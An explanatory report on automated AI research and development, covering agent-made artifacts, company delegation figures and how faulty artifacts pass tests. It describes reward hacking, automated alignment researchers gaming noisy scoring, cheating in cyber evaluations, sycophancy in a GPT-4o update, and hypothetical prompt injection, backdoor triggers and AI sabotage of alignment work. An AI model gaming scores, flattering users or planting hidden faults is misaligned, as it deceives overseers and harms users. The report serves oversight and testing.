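# Automated AI research and development: the safety of agent-made code, training and models that get deployed

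## What AI agents build and how it reaches users

In automated AI research and development, AI agents take over the work of building AI systems from people. An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) that works through many steps towards a goal someone gave it, using tools, for example to run code. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent asked to make a training run faster reads the code, edits it, launches the run, checks the timing and tries something else, perhaps for hours.

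Much of what an agent produces is discarded. An artifact is a product that outlasts the agent's session and that other people or programs use, such as a trained model, a dataset or a test result. Most users of an AI system never see these artifacts, but every answer they get depends on many of them. If an agent built one badly and nobody noticed, the fault stays in the artifact wherever it is used.

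Developers were already using AI to build AI by 2023, when Woodside's *Examples of AI Improving AI* collected cases of AI feedback replacing human feedback in training and of AI systems designing circuits for chips. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in his own name, calls the practice longstanding. A single system can now take on more of the work. The November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies advanced models, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test ideas of their own, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

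*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with people from AI companies, government and universities, divides the work between two jobs that exist in most AI companies. Research engineers write code, fix bugs, build simulated tasks and assemble datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and benchmarks, and interpret odd results. Most artifacts come from engineering work, where AI systems currently seem to help most. The tests used to evaluate those artifacts come largely from the scientists' work, so it matters a great deal whether agents take that over too.

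### The stages of building and running a model

Developers first gather web pages, books and code as training data, then remove duplicates, spam and anything they do not want the model to learn. *Understanding AI*, a plain-language guide, explains why with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". Nobody can read that much text, so software does the removal, and often that software is another language model. Toner and colleagues report that companies now use models as judges on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. This stage produces a dataset and the filter used to make it.

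Pre-training turns the dataset into a model. The program takes a stretch of text, predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), compares its prediction with the word that followed, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers to make the right word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The numbers are called weights, and *Understanding AI* gives the example of Llama, a family of open models with versions that have 7 billion and 70 billion weights. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* notes that sophisticated abilities develop from next-word prediction alone. The resulting artifact is a file of weights, which for practical purposes is the model, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

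A model fresh from pre-training only continues text, so it may well respond to a question by adding five more. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant or agent. Developers show the model good answers to imitate, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training shifts its weights towards whatever scored well. A program can check the answer to a sum but not to an open-ended question. AISI explains that for open-ended questions developers use a reward model, a second model that distils human judgement so that people need not rate every answer by hand. Post-training also needs environments, which are simulated tasks with a scorer attached. One company employee told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could have made himself. Post-training therefore produces example answers, environments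 and reward models as well as a new set of weights.

Agents can also work on safety post-training, the part of post-training that aims to reduce harmful or dishonest behaviour. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and scores methods for making another model safer.

In evaluation, testers give the model sets of questions and simulated jobs, and record how often it succeeds and how often it does something it should not. The artifact is the test result, which is easy to overlook because it does not run on any computer. But people act on it. For example, a company may use it to support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI ties the argument to a particular setting of training or deployment, so a safety case for one product does not automatically cover another. A wrong result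 can lead to a bad model being deployed even when every other artifact is sound.

Two more kinds of artifact, kernels and the serving stack, are used to run the model on real machines. A kernel is a small program that carries out one mathematical operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, on a GPU (a processor that does thousands of simple calculations at once) or similar chip. Training also uses kernels, so a faulty one can harm both training and the model's answers. The serving stack is the software that runs a trained model and returns its answers to users. Its settings include how precisely the chip stores each number and how many requests it handles together. A change to these settings that halves the electricity bill may also alter some of the answers.

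The faults that these artifacts can carry look quite different from one another:

| Artifact | What depends on it | A fault it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset or data filter | Every model that trains on the data | The filter drops most medical text in one language |
| Training or research code | Every experiment that runs the code | A script skips the end of each long file |
| Environment or reward model | The weights that come out of post-training | The scorer gives full marks for an empty answer |
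| Model weights | Every product that runs the model | The model agrees with users who are wrong |
| Evaluation result | The decision to release | The model had already seen the test questions |
| Kernel | Training and serving | Sums go wrong for unusually long inputs |
| Serving setting | Every answer to every user | Low precision garbles rare names |

### From request to release

Suppose a company's assistant invents answers when it does not know something, and a team asks an agent for training data to fix this. The team writes a specification that sets the goal, a budget, some limits, and a way to measure success. The assistant will be tested on 500 questions, half of which have no answer, and its score is the share on which it either answers correctly or rightly declines. People make the decisions at this step. The score they choose is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want.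 It covers only 500 questions, while they want an assistant that is honest with everyone about what it does not know.

The agent then writes a few thousand sample conversations, trains a copy of the model on them, runs the test, looks at the failures and revises the data. It makes every choice for hours at a time. It might raise the score by writing good examples, or it might notice that the unanswerable questions all contain made-up place names and write data that trains the model to decline whenever an unfamiliar name appears. The second approach is an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure, in this case the assistant's honesty.

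Reward hacking does not require bad intent. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, warns that agents without proper oversight might inadvertently optimise for proxies that introduce bias or security flaws into deployed models, but it does not measure this risk. Stronger evidence comes from a neighbouring field. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Breaking into a test network is a different task from writing training data, so the finding does not give a rate of cheating in AI development, but it makes cheating hard to dismiss as rare.

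The dataset then goes through an acceptance test, the checks an artifact must pass before anyone uses it. A good one includes a held-out test, which is kept hidden from whoever made the artifact. Here that could be a few hundred new questions from another team, with no made-up place names. The trick that worked on the known questions should fail on these.

Whoever writes the test effectively makes the decision at this step, and that may be another agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that agents are taking over code review and system validation as well as coding. *AIM* (2026) describes an automated research system that combines fixed checking programs with a "Solution Auditor", which looks for reward hacking and solutions to the wrong task. The paper acknowledges that these safeguards cannot remove every risk and calls for human review before such systems are applied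 to consequential work.

A person is supposed to approve the dataset. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that international scientists have called for a red line that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A reviewer might read only forty conversations out of several thousand, or only the score, and it is uncertain whether either would count. The problem gets worse as the volume of work grows. Inc. Russia, summarising a letter that AISI sent to the British prime minister in November 2026, reports the institute's concern that AI systems will produce more code and more experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to pass the checking to other AI systems, and errors that slip through could affect later generations of models.

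After approval, the company trains the full model on the new data and decides whether to release it, usually based on the evaluation results. If the company releases it, the serving stack starts delivering the new weights to users.

Some months later, another team is preparing a successor model, a later model built partly by an earlier one or from its output. The team finds the honesty dataset in the company's store and adds it to the training mix. Quite possibly nobody reassesses its quality, since it passed its test last time.

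### Artifacts compared with live actions

An agent can also do harm directly during a task, for instance by deleting files or attacking another computer. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) distinguishes the danger of an agent acting on its own in a programmer's working environment from the danger of it introducing mistakes into the software it helps write.

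A monitoring program can watch an agent's live actions, block a command or shut the agent down, and the agent does nothing further once the session ends. An artifact the agent has made causes harm mostly after the session. Suppose the honesty training data contained almost no Portuguese, and the released assistant still invents figures when someone asks in Portuguese about the dose of a medicine. All users share the same weights, so the fault affects every Portuguese speaker who asks that kind of question, and it remains until somebody finds it. English-language tests won't reveal it. A fault that passes every check and reaches use is called an escaped defect. If the company later has the assistant write training material for its successor, that material may include some of the invented doses.

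The Portuguese gap is an accident, but Strange Attractor's *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI systems will cause faults deliberately, by sabotaging alignment experiments (research on making AI systems do what people intend) or poisoning later training.

However, artifacts are much easier to check than actions. Nobody can unsend an email or undo a break-in. A file of weights doesn't change, so testers can run it ten thousand times, compare it with its predecessor, give it to outsiders and take as long as they like. Companies sometimes hold work back. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story of 30 November 2026, reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. After release, a company can also withdraw a faulty version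 from its own servers and go back to the old one.

These advantages are conditional. Ten thousand test runs in English do not show how a model behaves in Portuguese. Withdrawing a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and to find the affected models the company needs a provenance record, which is a tamper-evident account of who or what made an artifact, from which inputs and with which checks. A model held back from the public may also still be in use inside the company. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models in their own AI research before release, so the first users of a faulty model may well be the people and agents building the next one. A check at public release comes too late for them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly says that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development itself.

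### The separate concern about speed

Public debate about automated AI research is mostly about its pace. More capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. AISI notes that people often call this loop "recursive self-improvement" when it needs no human intervention. The fear is that dangerous abilities, in hacking or biology for example, could arrive before anyone knows how to handle them.

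The risks Toner and colleagues list include losing human understanding and control of the research, and losing time to respond. Faulty artifacts fall under the first. A faulty kernel gives wrong answers even if AI progress stalls. Very fast progress could also be dangerous without any faulty artifacts. So someone who expects AI progress to slow, as AISI acknowledges there are reasons it could, still has reason to care about what agents put into today's products.

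If each new model comes sooner after the last, testers have less time to find a fault before the next model inherits it.

A research paper also titled *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says that existing data, mostly scores on capability benchmarks, may not show whether oversight can keep pace with automation. One proposal is to set aside time for checks between training one model and using it to train the next. According to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic has voluntarily committed to a 14-day gap, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed 60 to 90 days for frontier models. Michael Sellitto, who heads the company's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, said that such a commitment would need a means of verification.

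## How much of this work AI companies delegate today

How long an AI company should wait between models depends partly on how much of the next model its agents are building, which outsiders can't observe directly. Early in 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the automation of AI research would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors", and so far it mostly has.

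Outsiders can test what agents are capable of. One benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. But such tests don't measure how much work a company delegates, since it can leave a capable agent unused or give important work to a poor one. Anthropic acknowledges in the same essay that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and says this is why it published internal data.

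Most of the evidence on delegation comes from companies measuring themselves. They have counted quite different things, so it is hard to rank one against another.

### Anthropic's code and the work Claude "leads"

Programmers merge a piece of code when they accept it into the shared codebase that their colleagues build on. Anthropic counted its merged code for May 2026 and found that Claude had written over 80% of it, up from low single digits before February 2025. (Press headlines on the essay vary: The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* is close to the company's wording, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* goes higher.)

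This share measures only who wrote the code, not who had the idea or checked the result. Code that Claude wrote counts toward it even if an engineer specified every function first. The share also doesn't distinguish a script that draws a chart from the program that trains the model.

It also doesn't show how much code is being produced. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers each produce about eight times as much code as before. If both figures cover the same period, Claude writes more than six times as much code per engineer as an engineer used to produce in total. The newsletter writer Zvi says in *AI #190* that the total was still growing exponentially in October 2026. By then Anthropic managed its code in Scion, an in-house replacement for GitHub (the site where many programmers store and review code). A small team had built Scion in five months.

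Google's figure is 75% of new code, which includes code that is never merged, so a gap of a few points between the two companies means little. But Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the policy research organisation RAND, found that several leading companies report that AI generates most of their new code.

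Code is only part of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that tries to cover the rest of its AI research and development, by rating how much of each piece of work Claude did. Three of its levels matter here:

- AI takes a substantial part. Inc. Russia, drawing on AISI's letter to the prime minister, puts this at over 90% of Anthropic's research work.
- Claude "leads", which means that it does most of the work while a person supervises. Anthropic labels this level AL4. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August.
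- AI develops a new model with no person involved. Anthropic has not recorded a case.

If the first two shares are percentages of the same total, AI did a good deal in roughly two thirds of the work, but a person still led it.

Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so Claude judged how much of the work Claude had done. It could have erred in either direction, for example by crediting itself with a project that a researcher had resolved in one short remark, or by classing a week of its own debugging as mere help. The rise from under 1% to 26% looks too steep to come from rating errors alone, at least if the same model rated both months with the same instructions. If Anthropic switched to a newer model in between, the switch could explain some of the rise. Having people rate a few hundred items without knowing Claude's answers would help show how accurate the ratings are.

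### OpenAI's agent-workdays and "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, measures the total running time of all agents in the company's research organisation in eight-hour workdays. In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. AISI's letter has a newer figure, which Inc. Russia reports as almost six agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from about half of one at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding equity.

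Running time measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full agent-workday. On the human side of the ratio, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Use is also very uneven. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent work a day, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The average of 3.1 probably overstates how much a typical researcher delegates and greatly understates how much the heaviest users delegate.

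OpenAI sorted the agents' output using the research group Epoch AI's scheme, which divides AI development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with marked increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output.

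The effects of agents' technical help are also visible outside the usage data. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. This is fairly good evidence that agents do this job well, and it is better evidence than a usage count, because researchers have good reason to go back to a colleague if an agent's fix doesn't work.

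OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based this judgement on its own measurements.

OpenAI's data on task success show how much direction the intern needs. The company had an AI classifier read records of agents' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

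So agents finished nearly half of those successful tasks without intervention, which is a lot for work that would take a person an afternoon or a whole day. But the method makes this result less impressive. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which may well include the research questions that are hardest to check. A classifier that reads a session can also count a task as done because the agent reported that it was, as a hurried reviewer might.

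### Decisions that people still make

AISI describes an industry in which people set research priorities and judge results, and OpenAI's account of its own work agrees. OpenAI says its people also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, but companies may never release some of their strongest systems.

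METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), though Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" in that direction.

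People also still decide when to stop or restrict work on a model, as OpenAI did last summer. On 7 August, after early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted where researchers could run it. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers used the freed machines for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total amount of reinforcement learning barely changed.

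The evidence that people keep the planning for themselves has a weakness. OpenAI measured agents' share of planning by how much text they produced, but decisions take few words. An agent that writes ten thousand lines of code and then adds "the second method looks more promising" has produced almost no planning text, yet if the researcher always follows that advice without checking it, the agent is setting the direction in practice. A better measure would be how often people overrule such advice, and whether they were right to.

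### Faster work and faster progress

A company whose agents work several times as many hours as its staff does not necessarily develop AI several times faster. At Anthropic, human code review became the slowest step as Claude wrote more code, which The Next Web calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

The law itself is short. If one part of a job used to take a share *p* of the time, and that part now goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes

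1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that writing code was half of the work of building a model, and that agents make it eight times faster. The whole then goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8 times, faster. Even if code appeared instantly, the whole could never go more than twice as fast while the other half stayed the same.

That fits what Anthropic reported in September 2026, when it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. But on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that much of the speed-up came from AI.

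The two findings are about different things. Anthropic asked whether AI had caused a lasting doubling. METR measured improvement on tasks with clear goals, where models may improve fastest, and could only guess at the cause. Outsiders also can't easily check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Still, METR saw the internal data and judged that a public risk report Anthropic issued in August understated the acceleration, which is some reason to suspect that the September finding understated it too.

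Anthropic has since changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-assisted research, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a document dated one day earlier, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

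Staff impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how difficult it is to get calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. OpenAI supports its data by reporting that many employees feel agents are meaningfully speeding up research. They may be right, but people who run many agents at once will feel faster whether or not the next model arrives any sooner.

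What happens next depends on the steps that are still slow. AISI listed shortages of computing power and new training data as possible constraints, along with AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. METR saw no convincing evidence that computing power, data or a lack of better algorithms would hold Anthropic back much within twelve months, though it added that its view had shifted during the assessment. METR's list does not include interpreting ambiguous results, which is also the step where a person is most likely to notice that an agent's good score means less than it seems.

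According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as an indicator of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Publishing these figures regularly would help track the pace of progress, but it would not show whether people or AI systems did the work.

### The missing figure

None of these measurements shows how much agent-made work goes into use without a person having read it closely. Each of them could move a long way while that amount stayed the same:

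| Measurement | Who made it | What it counts | How it could change with no change in unread work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of merged code | Anthropic | Accepted code that Claude wrote | Claude writes more, and people read all of the extra code |
| 26% of research work | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Work that Claude mostly did under supervision | People hand over more projects but check every result |
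| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI | Agents' running time | Agents run more experiments whose output nobody keeps |
| Interventions in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | OpenAI, with an AI classifier | Tasks in which a person stepped in at least once | People write clearer instructions, so they step in less often |

Interventions are especially easy to mistake for review. A researcher may correct an agent halfway through a task and never open the finished file, or leave the agent alone while it works and then check the result line by line.

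Answering the question would require knowing the share of artifacts in use that an agent made and no person read closely. Suppose two companies each merge 1,000 changes in a week. At the first, agents write 800 of the changes and people read 750 of them. At the second, agents write 400 and people read 200 of them. The first company delegates twice as much, but unread agent work makes up 5% of its merged changes, compared with 20% at the second.

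Before publishing such a share, a company would have to define what counts as reading. Opening a change and clicking "approve" after ten seconds presumably should not count. For a dataset, the company would have to report how many entries a person read and how that person chose them. Nobody can read a file of weights, so for a model the company would have to report which tests it ran and whether the agent that trained the model also wrote the tests. The share should also account for how much each change affects, since one unread line in the serving settings matters more than a thousand in an abandoned experiment.

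It would also help to know whether more defects escape in work that people haven't read than in work they have. A company that tracked this might find that close reading of routine code catches very little and that people could better spend the time on data and tests, or it might find the opposite. At present, neither those who trust agents' work nor those who distrust it can cite such a comparison.

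Anthropic's disclosures about code review can support either side. Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step, so people must still review a good deal of Claude's code. But a company in a hurry has the most reason to cut back on its slowest step, and engineers who produce eight times as much code can read all of it only if they read much faster or for much longer.

Sarma and colleagues found that no company systematically reports what share of its research it has automated, how much computing power it uses for AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in its models comes from AI's ideas. Reports on all three still wouldn't show what share of AI-made work goes unread. AISI plans to draft voluntary industry standards on transparency about automated research, which could include reporting that share.

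## How a faulty artifact passes its tests

When nobody reads an artifact closely, its release depends on the acceptance test. A faulty artifact can pass it in several different ways, and a check that catches one kind of fault may miss another.

### Kinds of fault

Sometimes a faulty artifact passes its tests because the specification left something out. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking in Claude Code, its programming agent, because long thinking sometimes made the screen appear frozen. In the company's tests, the new setting gave slightly less intelligent work and much shorter waits on most tasks, which looked like a good trade. But users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the company reversed the change after about a month. The tests may have measured intelligence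 and waiting time accurately, but they didn't cover how users weighed one against the other.

Tests can also miss an honest mistake. Later that March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break. The program should have deleted Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why. The code got through several human and automated reviews, tests of its parts and of the whole product, and everyday use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. It stayed in the product for fifteen days. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the same code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the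 surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. So some such mistakes should become easier to catch as reviewing models improve.

An agent can also game the proxy, as with the made-up place names in the honesty dataset. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by AARs to make models safer. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that noise in the scoring would favour it, which requires only a noisy test and permission to retry.

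The agent or its inputs may also be compromised. An agent that gathers training data reads web pages written by strangers, and one of those pages could contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction for any AI system reading it to leave out articles critical of a certain company. If the agent obeys, an outsider has biased the dataset, and a test that counts duplicates and spam won't detect it.

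The fault may instead be deliberate. An engineer with a grudge, or conceivably an AI system, could train a model to write insecure code only when a request contains a particular phrase.

It is often impossible to tell from an artifact whether a fault came from an honest mistake, an agent gaming the proxy or sabotage. A dataset without Portuguese looks the same whether the specification omitted the language, a script dropped it or someone removed it. But the cause affects how strongly a pass suggests that the artifact is sound. An honest mistake is unrelated to what the test covers, so a broader test has a fair chance of catching it. An agent that games the proxy leaves its faults where the test doesn't check, and a saboteur who knows the test can do the same on purpose.

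### Too few questions to show a drop

A faulty artifact can also pass a well-designed test by luck. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its assistant has become worse at general questions. The old version answers 70% of 200 test questions correctly. Those 200 are a sample of everything people might ask, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much such scores typically vary. For questions with right or wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

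√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.24 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated so that it contains the true value for 95% of samples, extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The old version's interval is therefore 70% plus or minus just under 6.4 points.

Suppose the company rejects the new version only if its interval lies entirely below the old one's. If the two intervals are about equally wide, they separate only when the score falls by about 12.7 points, so a new version that scores 58% passes. A version whose true score is 5 points lower would pass at least 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues used this kind of rule to check that their AARs had not damaged a model's general abilities, and they say it rules out only a collapse.

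This sort of rule is also easier to pass with a small test. With only 50 questions, each interval is twice as wide and a drop of 25 points can pass, so a team in a hurry would benefit from testing less. The company could instead require the team to show that any drop is smaller than, say, 3 points, which is harder to do with a small test.

The company can learn a good deal more from the same 200 questions. Miller recommends comparing two scores by calculating the standard error of their difference, which is more sensitive than checking whether their intervals overlap. If both versions answered the same questions, comparing them question by question is better still, because the same questions will tend to be hard for both. The table assumes that both versions score about 70% and, in the last two rows, that their results have a correlation of 0.5.

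| Method of comparison | Questions | Measured drop needed to reject the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals must not overlap | 200 | 12.7 points |
| Standard error of the difference, separate questions | 200 | 9.0 points |
| Question by question, same questions | 200 | 6.4 points |
| Question by question, same questions | 1,000 | 2.8 points |

Adding questions to a test reduces its margin of error, but halving the margin takes four times as many questions. In one of Miller's examples, a company that wants to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five needs about 970 questions. He suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, asking each question several times also reduces the margin. In another example, with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference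 from 13.2 points to 7.5.

The questions have to be independent, though. The company learns less from ten translations of one question than from ten different questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives.

Anthropic missed a small drop in Claude Code's performance in April 2026. The company had added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to keep text between steps even shorter. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. After release, one evaluation in a broader set showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction. The company doesn't say how large its pre-release tests were. They may have had too few questions to detect a 3% drop, or they may have left out the affected tasks, in which case more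 questions of the same sort would not have helped.

### The best of many tries

An agent rarely makes just one version of an artifact. It may make 150 and submit the one with the highest score, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is roughly what happened for each problem in their study. Suppose all 150 versions are equally good, and each would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 200 questions, their scores will vary around 70% by chance, so the version with the highest score will only have been the luckiest.

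Statisticians call the resulting overstatement the winner's curse. If the errors are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the best of 150 scores is on average about 2.65 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 3.24 points, that is 8.6 points, so the winner appears to get nearly 79% right. Much of the overstatement arises within the first few tries. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the average as 1.03 standard errors for the best of 4 and 1.77 for the best of 16, which would be 3.3 and 5.7 points here.

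Picking the luckiest of 150 equally good versions does harm only when someone relies on its score, since any of the others would have been just as good. If the company releases only versions that score at least 75%, around ten of the 150 will pass by luck, even though none is good enough to meet that standard.

The 8.6 points are too pessimistic for many real tests, because the errors usually aren't independent. Candidates mostly answer the same questions. If those happen to be easy, every candidate's score goes up together and none of them gets ahead, so less luck is left over to inflate the winner. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared eight set-ups of one language model with a budget of 64 exam questions. When all eight set-ups answered the same 64, the winning score overstated the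 best set-up's accuracy by 3.1 points. When each had 8 questions of its own, the overstatement was 18.9 points. (Part of this gap is simply the difference between 64 answers per set-up and 8.)

With plenty of data, the effect can almost vanish. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own program, which tries many prediction models on a table of data and had been choosing the winner by test score. They expected this to have inflated the results, but it had added only 0.27 points of accuracy on tables with a median of nearly 28,000 rows. Most of the program's false lead over its rivals came from using more computing time.

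The bias can be large when there is little data. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better. In loops that reused the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In related runs, at most 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements, so the loops were mostly choosing among changes that did nothing or made things worse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise finds that the bias is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the candidates are nearly equal. An agent refining an already good model may well face these conditions.

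The remedy is to test the winner again on questions that weren't used to choose it. Its luck on the first test doesn't carry over, so its expected score on 200 new questions is 70% again. The new test can still be too small to give a reliable score. Hu and Tang found that 64 new questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

The questions are also fresh only for the first winner tested on them. If that winner fails and the team sends the agent back to try again, testing the next winner on the same questions makes them part of the selection process. Agents can spoil a held-out test in the same way if they can see the results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes an automated research system that favoured candidates with good test results even when their training and validation results were worse.

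### Failures too rare to appear

Some faults matter even if they almost never occur, such as an assistant that very occasionally recommends a fatal dose. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failure at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. At any higher rate a clean result would be even less likely, so testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. They can't say that it is zero.

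Ten thousand conversations without a failure therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.03%. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each of them had one conversation a week, a 0.03% rate would mean 150,000 failures every week. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. That is feasible for short answers, but Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only in agent work that lasts for days.

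A targeted search usually finds rare failures in far fewer trials than random testing does. Suppose the assistant invents a figure in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, but in one of every 50 where someone asks in Portuguese about the dose of a medicine. Testers would need about 30,000 ordinary conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, but only about 150 Portuguese conversations about doses. Knowing where to search is difficult, but testers can start from complaints, faults in earlier versions and gaps in the training data. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would use a few records of a newly found failure to generate a whole test for it.

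A targeted search doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers deliberately chose unusual conversations. If the search finds nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place. A model that misbehaves only when it receives one secret phrase will pass millions of random trials and most targeted ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of the three calculations helps if the test doesn't check for the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model with a fault its tests didn't check for, and had to withdraw it within days.

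OpenAI had made five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how. Staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. During reinforcement learning, they used several reward signals to score the model's answers, for instance on correctness, helpfulness and safety.

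The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. The update made other changes too, including to the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of honesty or their real interests.

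The model then went through its pre-release tests. It did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Experienced OpenAI staff also chatted with the model. Nobody had specifically asked them to check for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone, but a few said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

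OpenAI relied on good test results despite vague unease among some of its experts. It later called this "the wrong call".

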